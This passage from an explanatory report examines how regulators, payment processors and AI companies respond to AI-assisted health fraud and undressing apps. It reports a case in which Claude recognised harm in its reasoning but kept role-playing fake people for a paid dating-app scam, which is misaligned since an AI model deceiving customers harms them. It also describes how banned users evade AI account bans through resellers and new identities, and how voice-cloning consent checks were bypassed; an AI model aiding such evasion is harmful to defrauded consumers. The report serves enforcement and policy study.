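Within days of Dupré's first article in May 2025, the altered photographs were gone from medvi.org's homepage. By March 2026 the homepage again had a "Melissa C", a "Sandra K" and a "Michael P", with new faces and bodies. The press had made the stolen photographs embarrassing, and an image model could supply replacements that nobody would recognise from *Newsweek*. Dupré could still spot the replacements because they were badly made, with Sandra's fingers melting into her phone, but better image models remove that weakness.

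Private lawsuits began the same month. According to Health API Guy, a health technology newsletter, Jona Siuksta sued in Florida over unsolicited texts advertising semaglutide. Medvi received the complaint on 20 May and did not respond. Siuksta dropped the case, perhaps after a settlement. About six months later, Kymberly Starling filed a similar complaint in California over texts she said she had received in August. If both plaintiffs are right, the first lawsuit did not stop the messages. In September 2025, a consumer group asked the FTC to investigate the company.

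In November a customer from North Carolina brought the lawsuit over the tirzepatide tablets. The customer had bought them through Medvi but sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy, Triad Rx, under a federal racketeering law. According to the complaint, Medvi was one of dozens of storefronts in OpenLoop's network, many of them nearly identical. If that is right, closing Medvi alone would do little to reduce sales of the tablets, because another storefront could send the next customer's order to the same companies. The storefronts all depend on OpenLoop, so a court order against it could reach all of them.

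The spam lawsuit filed on 20 March 2026, *James v. Medvi*, could cost Medvi the most. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for every email under California's anti-spam law, and they say the class includes at least 100,000 people. If each of those 100,000 people received one email, the total would be $100 million, a quarter of Medvi's 2025 sales. A court would first have to certify the class and find Medvi responsible for its affiliates' emails.

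### The FDA letter and the April publicity

The FDA's letter to Medvi was one of 30 that it sent to telehealth companies on 20 February 2026 and published on 3 March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. The FDA's main objections were that putting Medvi's name on pictures of vials and bottles implied that Medvi made the drugs, and that describing them as having the "same active ingredient" as Wegovy or Zepbound implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency warned that it could seize the products or seek an injunction if Medvi did not correct the violations.

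Medvi took its name off the bottles on its homepage, and medvi.io went offline. But on 9 April, seven weeks after the letter, a "welcome" page on medvi.org still showed a Medvi-branded bottle of tirzepatide tablets beside AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats. When the FDA announced the whole batch of letters, it objected mainly to the bottles and the claims of sameness, so a company could satisfy those objections and still use invented patients and doctors.

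The *Times* profile, unlike the letter, led thousands of people to look at Medvi's adverts. By 6 April many of the invented doctors seemed to have disappeared, and on 10 April Medvi removed two real doctors from its site after Buntz had asked them for comment. After Business Insider put its findings to Gallagher, the number of active adverts mentioning Medvi fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800.

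The number of adverts fell quickly, but it isn't known who took them down. Gallagher, the affiliates and Meta all had reason to. If affiliates placed 30 per cent of the adverts, they had about 1,500, and removing all of those would not explain the whole fall of 2,200. Gallagher's 30 per cent may have referred to spending, however, and affiliates could easily have run more adverts per dollar than the company did. The count also covers only adverts that mention Medvi by name, so it would have missed any that an affiliate edited to remove the name but keep the link.

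More than half of the adverts were still running after the company's worst week of publicity to that point. The count does not show how many of those were misleading.

### Since April 2026

Affiliate selling continued. Newswire's *MEDVi Under Fire* is a promotional release with affiliate links that looks like a report on the scandal. It goes through the FDA letter, then invites men to judge QUAD, Medvi's erectile dysfunction product, on its merits and to ignore headlines about a different product line. Someone who searched for the company's troubles before buying could land on an advert for the company.

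On 16 June 2026 the FDA published 25 more warning letters over compounded GLP-1 drugs. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) names four of the recipients, none of them Medvi. Some of these companies had described their drugs as clinically studied ingredients, or as coming from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". Both phrases suggest official approval without making the comparison to Wegovy that the agency had challenged in February. This is consistent with sellers rewording their claims in response, but the letters went to different companies, so that may not be what happened.

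Reports of an FTC case against Medvi may have confused it with the telehealth company Hims & Hers, one of the largest online sellers of weight-loss drugs. The FTC, Los Angeles County and Utah sued Hims & Hers on 29 July 2026 (Godoy, 2026, *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info*). The suit, which is unrelated to AI, alleges that the company passed customers' health information to Meta and Snap and made its subscriptions deceptive and hard to cancel. Five more states joined in November, according to the FTC.

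### What a warning letter can do

A warning letter tells a company what the agency thinks is illegal, asks for a reply and threatens stronger action, but it imposes no penalty. An agency can send many of them because it doesn't have to go to court. The FDA said in its March announcement that it had sent thousands of letters about drug advertising in six months, more than in the previous ten years, but it didn't say how many recipients complied. Most of those letters did not go to companies like Medvi. The FDA sent more than 40 to telehealth sellers of compounded drugs in late 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026). With the 30 in February and 25 in June, that makes about 95.

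The September 2025 letters were the FDA's first attempt to police telehealth platforms directly, according to PBS's *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies*. The platforms had long argued that drug advertising rules did not apply to them, so the letters were valuable partly because they showed the whole industry that the FDA disagreed.

Letters are slow, though. The FDA looked at the websites in December 2025 and wrote on 20 February, at least seven weeks later. At its average rate for 2025, Medvi would have taken in more than $50 million in that time. In *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), the FDA gave another company in the same batch 15 working days to answer. If Medvi had the same time, its deadline was 13 March.

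The agencies' most extensive experience with letters came during the pandemic. On 9 March 2020 the FTC and FDA wrote jointly to seven sellers of supposed COVID-19 remedies, including colloidal silver and essential oils, and gave them 48 hours to reply. By spring 2021 the FTC had written to more than 350 sellers, and it told Congress that the great majority had quickly dropped their claims.

Eric Nepute, a Missouri chiropractor who sold vitamin D and zinc, got a letter in May 2020 but did not comply. In April 2021 the Justice Department sued him on the FTC's behalf, alleging that he had gone on to advertise his products as more effective than the vaccines. It was the first case under a December 2020 law that let courts fine sellers of false COVID-19 cures for a first offence, a power the FTC does not have over health claims in general. A few lawsuits were enough to show other sellers that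 they could be sued too. Obeying was also easy, because a seller could delete the word "coronavirus" and go on selling the same vitamins for "immune support".

FDA warning letters work less well when obeying them means giving up the product. A 2022 *JAMA* study by Pieter Cohen and colleagues followed 31 supplements whose makers had received letters over prohibited ingredients. The makers had recalled one of the 31. Nine were still on sale online an average of six years after the letters, and five of those nine contained at least one prohibited ingredient.

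Recalls go further than letters but have the same problem. For an earlier study, in *JAMA* in 2014, Cohen's team bought 27 supplements an average of nearly three years after the makers had recalled them because the FDA found drugs in them. Two-thirds still contained a banned drug. The team could test only products that were still on sale, so the proportion for all recalled supplements is lower. Of the 274 recalled products, about one in ten was both available and suitable for testing.

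The high rate of compliance during the pandemic is therefore a poor guide to how much harm letters prevent. A seller can rewrite a page in an afternoon, or faster with a chatbot. Medvi removed some lettering from the bottles shown on its homepage.

A published letter is more useful if other companies act on it. From 3 March, Meta, card processors and OpenLoop could all read the FDA's letter to Medvi, but a month later Meta was still running more than 5,000 adverts that mentioned the company. A coalition of 35 attorneys general had already asked Meta in December 2025 to enforce its own rules on weight-loss adverts and do more about AI-generated content in them, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Pushes Meta to Act* (2025). If an advertising platform stopped a company's adverts when the FDA published a warning, and restarted them once the company had answered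 it, the company would lose days or weeks of sales rather than an afternoon's work.

### NextMed and the law on fake testimonials

The FTC has already shown that it can punish companies for fake patient testimonials without any rule about AI. On 14 July 2025 it announced a settlement with NextMed, a New York company that sold memberships for access to doctors who could prescribe Wegovy and Ozempic. Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* reports that all three commissioners voted for it. NextMed had advertised "only $79 for your first month" without disclosing what the medicine would cost. The FTC also alleged that the company made unsupported weight-loss claims and used fake reviews and testimonials.

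The FTC treated the testimonials as ordinary deception because the patients' stories were false. The tool used to make them would not have mattered. The FTC could bring the same charge over "Michael P" and his altered photograph, but it would have to show that Medvi was responsible for the page.

NextMed paid $150,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*. At its 2025 rate, Medvi took in that much every three and a quarter hours. NextMed was presumably much smaller, but a payment of this size would be a minor expense for any company with an effective advert.

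The order matters more than the money because it binds the founder, Robert Epstein, and the chief executive, Frank Leonardo, as well as the company, so they can't escape it by starting another telehealth firm. The FTC has since given it final approval, and a breach can now bring civil penalties. The order doesn't bind other sellers who copy NextMed's adverts, but since October 2024 a separate FTC rule has allowed civil penalties for a first offence if a seller knowingly uses fake testimonials.

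## Account bans by AI companies

In an account ban, an AI company cuts off a user who broke its rules. A ban's effect depends on whether the company notices the fraud and how soon the seller finds a substitute. Medvi's founder named five AI tools he used, so losing one account would hardly have slowed him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they detect. The reports describe in some detail what fraudsters did with AI, but include very little about what they did after a ban.

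### What the company can see

A chatbot company can read what the user types and what the model writes back. It also has the sign-up details, the network address and, for subscribers, a payment card. It doesn't see the advert as it ran, the sale or the customer's complaint. A card network can count the complaints but never reads the sales pitch.

The companies acknowledge this limit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) draws its evidence about a fake dating agency mainly from what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

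Sometimes the fraud isn't visible in the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to play the people on them. Customers paid to keep chatting with what the apps advertised as real people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that the customer was paying or had been misled. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

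Outsiders who see a finished video can make connections that the AI company can't. Reporters at the French newspaper *20 Minutes* and the British radio station LBC separately found deepfakes of well-known people with links to products from one company, Wellness Nest, according to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*. The links alone don't prove who made the videos, but the company that supplied the video tool would not have had the links.

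### Why supplement copy is hard to judge

A user might ask a chatbot for three short reviews of turmeric capsules by women in their sixties whose knees feel better. An honest shop might want to shorten real customer letters, and an agency might want sample text for a client to replace. A fraudster would publish the reviews as they are. All three could type the same request, because nothing in it shows whether the women exist.

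An AI company can refuse some requests, such as one for an advert that calls a capsule a cure for diabetes, but the seller can ask for milder copy and add the cure claim afterwards.

Banning people for such requests would catch many honest users. If 500 of the 10,000 users who ask for supplement adverts in a month are frauds, a filter that flags 80 per cent of the frauds and 10 per cent of the honest users would flag 400 frauds and 950 honest users. About 70 per cent of the bans would be mistakes. For 95 per cent of the bans to be correct, the standard Meta's software used for banning advertisers, the filter could wrongly flag only about 21 of the 9,500 honest users.

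A scammer's request can also look responsible. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an investment scam, very probably run from Nigeria, whose operators pointed ChatGPT to a social network's published terms and asked whether their proposed adverts complied, as a careful, honest advertiser might.

### Fraud cases in the threat reports

OpenAI described two more scams in its February 2026 report and another in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). None of the cases in the table involved health products, but the users gave the AI much the same work that a supplement seller needs done.

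| Case | What the users did with AI | How it came to light | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, October 2025 | Translated messages, wrote websites and posts, invented experts | One network texted an OpenAI investigator; no explanation for the others | Scammers "very often" try to restart |
| "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, February 2026 | Wrote adverts, ran a flirtatious chatbot, translated | No explanation | No information |
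| "False Witness", fake law firms that offered to recover scam victims' money, February 2026 | Translated messages, wrote posts, made fake lawyers' documents | No explanation | No information |
| Romance, investment and gambling scams from Cambodia, July 2026 | Invented people, translated messages, forged passports and legal notices | Lead from WhatsApp | OpenAI took steps to make a return harder |
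| Dating apps run by a Chinese studio, September 2026 | Ran more than 4,700 invented people | No full explanation; sign-up patterns often expose accounts of this kind | No information |

Most of these groups were organised businesses with supervisors and shifts, so as a whole they were not low-sophistication actors, but the workers using AI often needed little skill. In the October 2025 cases, most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and OpenAI found that the scammers were fitting AI into methods they already used.

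Some banned users were careless. One user in the Date Bait network gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice, and others asked about the penalties for online fraud. Scam centres used ChatGPT for staff rosters, dormitory lists and debt records. Such users are easier to recognise than someone who asks for a pill advert and logs off, so the published cases probably overstate how well the companies detect small sellers. Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical.

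The reports also suggest that AI was rarely the reason a scam worked. Date Bait found its victims through paid social media adverts with keywords such as "golf" and "yachts", and OpenAI concluded that the targeting seemed to be a main reason people responded. In a propaganda case, posts from the same AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views on some accounts and almost none on others. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its models' contribution, but the European supplement network also did well with old photographs and a large supply of Facebook pages.

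The main exception is the dating studio, which could not have worked at the same scale without a language model. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 customers talked to the invented people. The studio also hired real people for video calls, about one for every three AI profiles, to make the apps seem genuine.

Anthropic says that its general checks for abusive sign-ups often catch accounts like the studio's, because most of these accounts came through networks that resell access. This suggests that sign-up and network records can expose a user whose conversations look harmless.

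### How many banned users return

None of these fraud cases includes a figure for how many banned users came back. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and one user can have many accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying the abilities of Anthropic's models.

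The same report's clearest account of a banned user returning doesn't involve fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold access to its models to biologists in countries it doesn't serve. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. That operator had technical skill and paying customers, so a pill seller might not return as fast, though a pill seller also has far less to rebuild.

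The PayPal study of booters counted how many days an account survived and how many sellers could still take payments. An AI company could usefully do something similar by reporting how many users it banned for fraud and how many of them it found again within, say, 90 days. The second number would be a minimum, since the company can't count people who returned unrecognised.

### Images, video and voices

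Endorsements need faces and voices, which often come from smaller companies. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of voice-cloning products from six companies, summarised in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, and found that four of the companies lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning.

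Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They asked the testers only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to use the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better protection, though the testers found it easy to get around Descript's requirement for a recorded consent statement. Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript needed only a name and an email address to open an account. Someone banned elsewhere could therefore have opened an account with one of them in minutes.

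Consumer Reports wants companies to confirm the speaker's consent by technical means. A company could, for example, ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, then compare the voice with the sample. This would make it harder to copy the Taiwanese surgeon whose likeness sold lozenges, but it would not prevent the use of an invented doctor with an invented voice.

People can also use image tools to forge documents. The False Witness scammers used ChatGPT to make a membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and a health fraudster could ask it for a fake medical licence.

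AI-made videos have already sold supplements without much help from a chatbot. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* is about Rosabella, a company that sold some products the FDA recalled. Harry Chang, who made videos for Rosabella, explained on YouTube how one AI-made clip about a "Nigerian secret" for a clean liver had earned him $67,420, according to his video's title. He had copied the script from another account, so a chatbot ban would not have affected him. If a video tool had banned him, he could probably have made the pictures with another.

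TikTok told the *New York Times* that it removes and bans adverts with false health claims, while Meta labels AI-generated ones, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. Both companies act after the advert has been made. A labelled advert keeps running, and a patient who knows the doctor on screen is artificial may still believe the claim.

### Other companies, resellers and open-weight models

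A user whom one company bans can try another, and companies have not always refused the same requests. Modi et al. (2026) describe tests from 2023 in which researchers asked several chatbots to write convincing false health information. Claude 2 refused every request, while GPT-4, Google's Bard and Llama 2, an open-weight model, frequently complied. These results are too old to show which companies are strict now, but they show that what one company's chatbot refuses to write can be easy to get from another's.

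Writing false health claims takes little model capability. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, which matters to a hacker looking for a new software flaw, but Llama 2 could already write such claims in 2023, on a public website that required no technical skill. Its successors are much better. A seller can run one on a rented or personal computer, where no AI company can close the account, or use it through a hosting company, which can then cut off access itself.

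Some fraudsters already use models from more than one company. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model for the short replies that its human workers sent, and a third model to edit pictures. Anthropic shared what it knew with the other companies. Otherwise, its ban would have left the studio with the other two models.

Resellers weaken account bans further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes services that pool many accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on one account does not interrupt any customer for long. The group found such tools mainly among state-linked hackers, and its report covers hacking and propaganda, not sales to consumers. A low-skill seller could still benefit by buying access from a reseller, much as counterfeiters bought card processing from specialists. But if AI companies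 ban a reseller's whole pool of accounts, they cut off all of its customers.

The hackers Google tracks go to some trouble to use the leading commercial models, mostly for help with code, even though criminals have cheaper options. The models must therefore be worth something extra to these hackers. There is no comparable evidence that supplement sellers would pay more for better-written text about joint pain.

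### What an identity check would add

Most AI companies learn little about a new user. Google describes tools that automate registration, including passing CAPTCHAs and entering codes sent by text message. Many of the accounts that Anthropic banned for copying its models used false names and fake or stolen cards.

Checking an official document would make a new account harder to open. It would also let a company recognise a returning user it had banned, but not one banned by another company. Card networks went further with the MATCH list, which every acquiring bank has to consult. AI companies exchange information case by case, as OpenAI did with WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, and their published reports mention no shared list that a company must check before accepting a customer.

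A mistaken ban would do more damage on a shared list. A copywriter wrongly banned by one company can now switch to another, but with a shared list could lose access to all of them for years. The list would also have to separate fraudsters from people who broke other rules, such as those on location, since the 1.45 million bans include both. To enforce it, the companies would have to identify every user, including people who use chatbots to protect themselves from scams. OpenAI sees millions of attempts a month to find out whether a message is a scam, and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

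After reviewing cases of risky biological research, Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably tell a harmful purpose from a useful one when the requests are alike, and proposed offering its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has verified. The same reasoning applies to supplement adverts, but few companies would check a user's identity before writing one, because the possible harm is smaller and the user can get the same text elsewhere.

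### What a ban costs a seller

Suppose the seller from the earlier example, who clears $20,000 in a 30-day month, also spends $60,000 a month on adverts. If an AI company closes the seller's account, opening and setting up another takes two hours, which the seller values at $50 an hour, and a $20 subscription. The ban costs $120, or 0.2 per cent of the monthly advertising budget. The seller loses no sales, because adverts already made keep running. Losing a merchant account cost the same seller about $5,330, or 44 times as much, not counting any money the bank kept from the holdback.

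The table changes the assumptions one at a time. It assumes that whenever the company closes an account, the seller opens another.

| Assumption | Cost of one closure | Closures a month that would use up $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller opens a new AI account | $120 | 167 |
| The AI also answers customers, and a ban stops sales for a day | $787 | 26 |
| AI companies share identities, and the seller pays a straw owner $1,000 to sign up | $1,120 | 18 |
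| Shared identities and a lost day of sales | $1,787 | 12 |
| A bank closes the merchant account | $5,330 | 4 |

Apex, the free-trial seller, allegedly paid each of its straw owners $1,000 a month. With shared identities, a ban every week would cost about $4,800 a month, which looks like enough to ruin a beginner.

But sellers don't have to keep buying AI accounts. If a freelance writer and a designer would do the same work for $2,000 a month, bans will never cost a seller more than that, however often they come. If *s* is the monthly cost of doing without the account, bans put a seller out of business only when both *f* × *c* and *s* are greater than the monthly margin *m*. Here *s* is $2,000 and *m* is $20,000, so even a perfect system of bans would take a tenth of the margin. It would put out of business only sellers whose monthly margin is less than $2,000. With a free open-weight model,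 *s* could be close to zero, and almost no sellers would have to stop.

A merchant account has no such cheap alternative. Savage estimated that the pharmacies' sales fell to about a tenth of their previous level when they lost card payments.

Bans would matter more to sellers who rely on AI to hold conversations. If one person can send 500 messages a day, the dating studio would have needed about 340 people to replace Claude. At the Moldovan phone operator's wage of $20 a day, they would cost roughly $200,000 a month. A supplement network that used AI voices in place of 50 such operators a day would have to spend $30,000 a month to hire people again, and would lose sales while it trained them. That could use up the whole margin of a business like the one in the example. Sellers who automate phone calls would save on wages but be more vulnerable to bans, at least until open-weight voice models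 are good enough to do the job.

### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

A government could also hold a toolmaker responsible for what its users do. The FTC tried this in September 2024 with Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a tool for reviews and testimonials. According to *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones.

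The complaint alleged that Rytr had given others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, relying on a doctrine that makes a supplier liable for helping a deceptive seller. It also alleged that selling a tool that could generate reviews without regard to their accuracy was unfair to consumers. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

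Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the Rytr order. Ferguson then became chairman, and President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI. In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* names three situations in which courts or the commission have accepted the doctrine that a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception: the supplier provides the deceptive marketing itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The commission found that Rytr fitted none of them. Its users, not the company, would have produced any false review, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft a real one. The complaint also did not allege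 that any false review had been published. On unfairness, the commission found no evidence of injury to consumers and said the complaint had ignored the tool's benefits.

Ferguson wrote in his dissent that the theory would also condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else a fraudster might use. The comparison is weaker for a testimonial generator than for a general chatbot. Unlike a pencil, a testimonial generator supplies a satisfied customer's story, and few people have a thousand honest reviews to write. But a shop or an agency might, and the 2024 complaint did not show which kind of user Rytr had. If Rytr kept its users' output, investigators could have searched for the same text on shopping sites. One match could have shown that a fake review had reached customers, though not that Rytr knew.

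The original order would have done little to stop Rytr's dishonest customers, because it bound only one company and covered only services that were dedicated to reviews or promoted for that purpose. Those customers could have used a general chatbot to write the same testimonials.

The 2025 reasoning leaves a supplier liable if it has reason to know about the fraud. Payment processors often have that reason, because a chargeback rate of 18 per cent is hard to explain without fraud. An AI company has no comparable figure and rarely sees the advert. Investigating could give it the knowledge that makes it liable, so a company that fears lawsuits might investigate less. A law could reduce this problem by protecting a company that investigates and then closes the account, as Taiwan's does for advertising platforms.

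The case for liability may be stronger for voice cloning than for written reviews. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn there was a good argument that some of the companies were violating the FTC Act and state consumer protection laws. She said this before the FTC reversed the Rytr order, but the reversal doesn't bind the states. A voice-cloning company can also check for consent before it copies a voice, whereas a chatbot company can't check whether the customer described in a review exists. Gedye acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates the remedy, since a fraudster can use it without an account.

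## AI undressing apps: the same controls outside health

Undressing apps are websites and phone apps that use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Their operators run a similar business to the supplement sellers. They want profit, pay affiliates for customers, advertise on social media and need a way to take payment. Card processors, advertising platforms, city lawyers, hosting companies and legislatures have all acted against the trade since 2024, so it is a test of whether the pattern in the health cases holds outside health.

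Undressing sites harm someone other than the customer, usually a woman or girl who never dealt with the site. Someone who buys a false cure can dispute the charge or complain, but the customer of an undressing site gets more or less what they paid for. In a survey by the charity Thorn, 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, according to the Online Journalism Awards. Some customers want to do damage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes a forum user who asked for pictures of a teacher in order to threaten her job.

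### The sites and their prices

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 sites in July 2024. They recorded what each site advertised and did not upload anyone's photograph. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Ten told users they needed the consent of the person in the picture, three of them only in the terms of service, and none checked whether users had it.

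An image cost 31 cents on average at each site's cheapest paid tier. Eight sites ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their terms paid affiliates 25 to 50 per cent of revenue, much as the illegal pharmacies did. Five sold access to their own model so that other people could open sites under new names. One company can therefore supply several sites, as OpenLoop allegedly did for dozens of telehealth storefronts.

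Lakatos and Mantzarlis made a larger count in 2025 for Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. They reviewed 85 sites and called the trade "remarkably resilient". *Wired*, reporting on their work, put the sites' combined traffic at an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The table compares their results with those of Gibson, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the most recent check, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

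| Study | Date | Sites | Traffic | Large companies that served them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | July 2024 | 20 | Not measured | Google sign-in on 12 |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis | 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors a month | Amazon or Cloudflare for 62, Google sign-in on 53 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | March 2026 | 181 | More than 40 million visitors a month | Cloudflare for 104, Vercel for 28 |
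| Mantzarlis | December 2026 | The 10 most visited | More than 38 million visits in October | Cloudflare and Google |

These rows don't measure growth, because each study drew up its own list, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also included face-swapping and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards. Indicator (2025) is a better guide to growth. It followed ten leading sites and found that their visits rose 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025. Most of the controls described below had begun by then.

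Indicator put the trade's revenue at about $36 million a year, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the businesses that support the trade. The pharmacy programme SpamIt alone took in about $31 million a year. Divided evenly among 85 sites, $36 million comes to about $35,000 a month each, though the largest surely earn far more. An average site would therefore struggle to pay what an illicit pharmacy paid to set up a dedicated merchant account.

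### How the sites take payment

Many operators don't need a merchant account. Of the 20 sites Gibson studied, 17 took cryptocurrency and five took nothing else, while eight took PayPal and seven took cards. Four gave customers a discount of 10 to 20 per cent for paying in cryptocurrency. The discount is roughly what a high-risk merchant loses in card fees, and customers can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

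Newer sites have made this easier for customers who own no cryptocurrency. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to an intermediary that settled with the site in cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar checkout page, but the site has no merchant account for a bank to close. One site with more than a million visitors a month advertised for people to collect payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Cash App. It promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month, at least as much as Apex allegedly paid its straw owners.

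Sites that take only cryptocurrency made up a quarter of Gibson's sample, a surprisingly large share given that the pharmacies lost most of their sales without cards. The sites' customers may be as determined as the pharmacies' oxycodone buyers, because ordinary shops don't sell what they want. Some may also prefer to keep the purchase off a card statement. Nobody has measured how many customers give up at the checkout, but the figures for booters suggest that it could be a large share. If so, these sites might earn much more if they took cards, even though they can survive without them.

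### Civitai and its card processor

Card processors have had more influence over Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, including small add-on models that reproduce a particular person's face. Civitai is not an undressing app, and much of its material doesn't involve real people, but 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

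Civitai says payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose card payments. That spring it made a partial concession, banning several kinds of sexual content and stopping users from earning money from models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The processor was not satisfied, and Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop on Friday, May 23. The processor ended service a day before that date.

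Within days, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws, but also said it was required for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime. About nine months after the ultimatum, it was offering card payments only on a separate site without adult content.

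Civitai stayed open without moving, but it changed its payment methods and, unlike the pharmacies, gave up part of its product. The closest parallel is the two software sellers that kept their banks by dropping the programs of the manufacturer that complained. A business with plenty of other customers can drop one line of goods and stay in business, which a site that sells only undressing can't do.

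The models themselves remained available. Users had started copying them as soon as the first restrictions appeared, and the notice period gave them time to finish. 404 Media found that they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. In July 2025 a second marketplace, Tensor.Art, also restricted sexual models and models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors. But people can share free copies without a payment processor. In July 2026 The Next Web reported on an audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found that only 3 per cent of the apps it examined on Hugging Face moderated their own output.

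The payment processors' demand also hurt Civitai's lawful users, because it covered all adult content, most of which may not have used a real person's likeness. Critics had similarly complained that Operation Choke Point hurt lawful businesses.

### Meta's suit against the maker of CrushAI

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a group of undressing apps called CrushAI (Meta, *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2025). The complaint listed more than 87,000 adverts, placed through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. That is about 640 adverts a page, compared with about 16 for the European supplement sellers, which suggests that CrushAI's pages stayed up for some time. The company also changed its web addresses often and used harmless pictures to get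 past review.

Meta had already removed CrushAI's adverts, and the company had come back each time. A court order would make returning riskier, but only for Joy Timeline. The FTC's cases against diet-pill sellers had the same limit. It isn't clear whether CrushAI's own adverts stopped, but other operators' adverts continued. Between 10 September 2025 and its year-end review, Indicator found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram, which brought its total for the year to more than 25,000. In December 2026 Mantzarlis again found adverts on Meta, for the platform behind one of the ten biggest sites.

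Even a complete ban on adverts might hurt these sites less than it would hurt a supplement seller. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 161 million visits to ten leading sites over three months. Display adverts brought in 2.7 per cent of visits and social media 3.6 per cent, while more than half came directly to the site and a quarter came from unpaid search results. These shares understate the adverts' importance, because a customer who first arrived through an advert may type the address next time, but they still suggest that search engines are better placed than advertising platforms to limit access. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to undressing tools on the first page of results, while six chatbots that the institute asked for a list refused.

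### San Francisco's lawsuits

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited undressing sites. By June 2025 his office reported that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. One operator, Briver, settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

Some of the ten would probably have disappeared anyway. Four of the 24 sites that Gibson and colleagues started with were gone by July 2024, before the city sued. But ten out of 16 in under a year is a much higher proportion, so the suit probably had an effect. A site that only blocked Californians kept the rest of its customers, much as Meta kept its revenue by showing Taiwan's blocked adverts elsewhere. The $100,000 would be about three months' revenue for a site of average size.

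### Hosting, sign-in and the app stores

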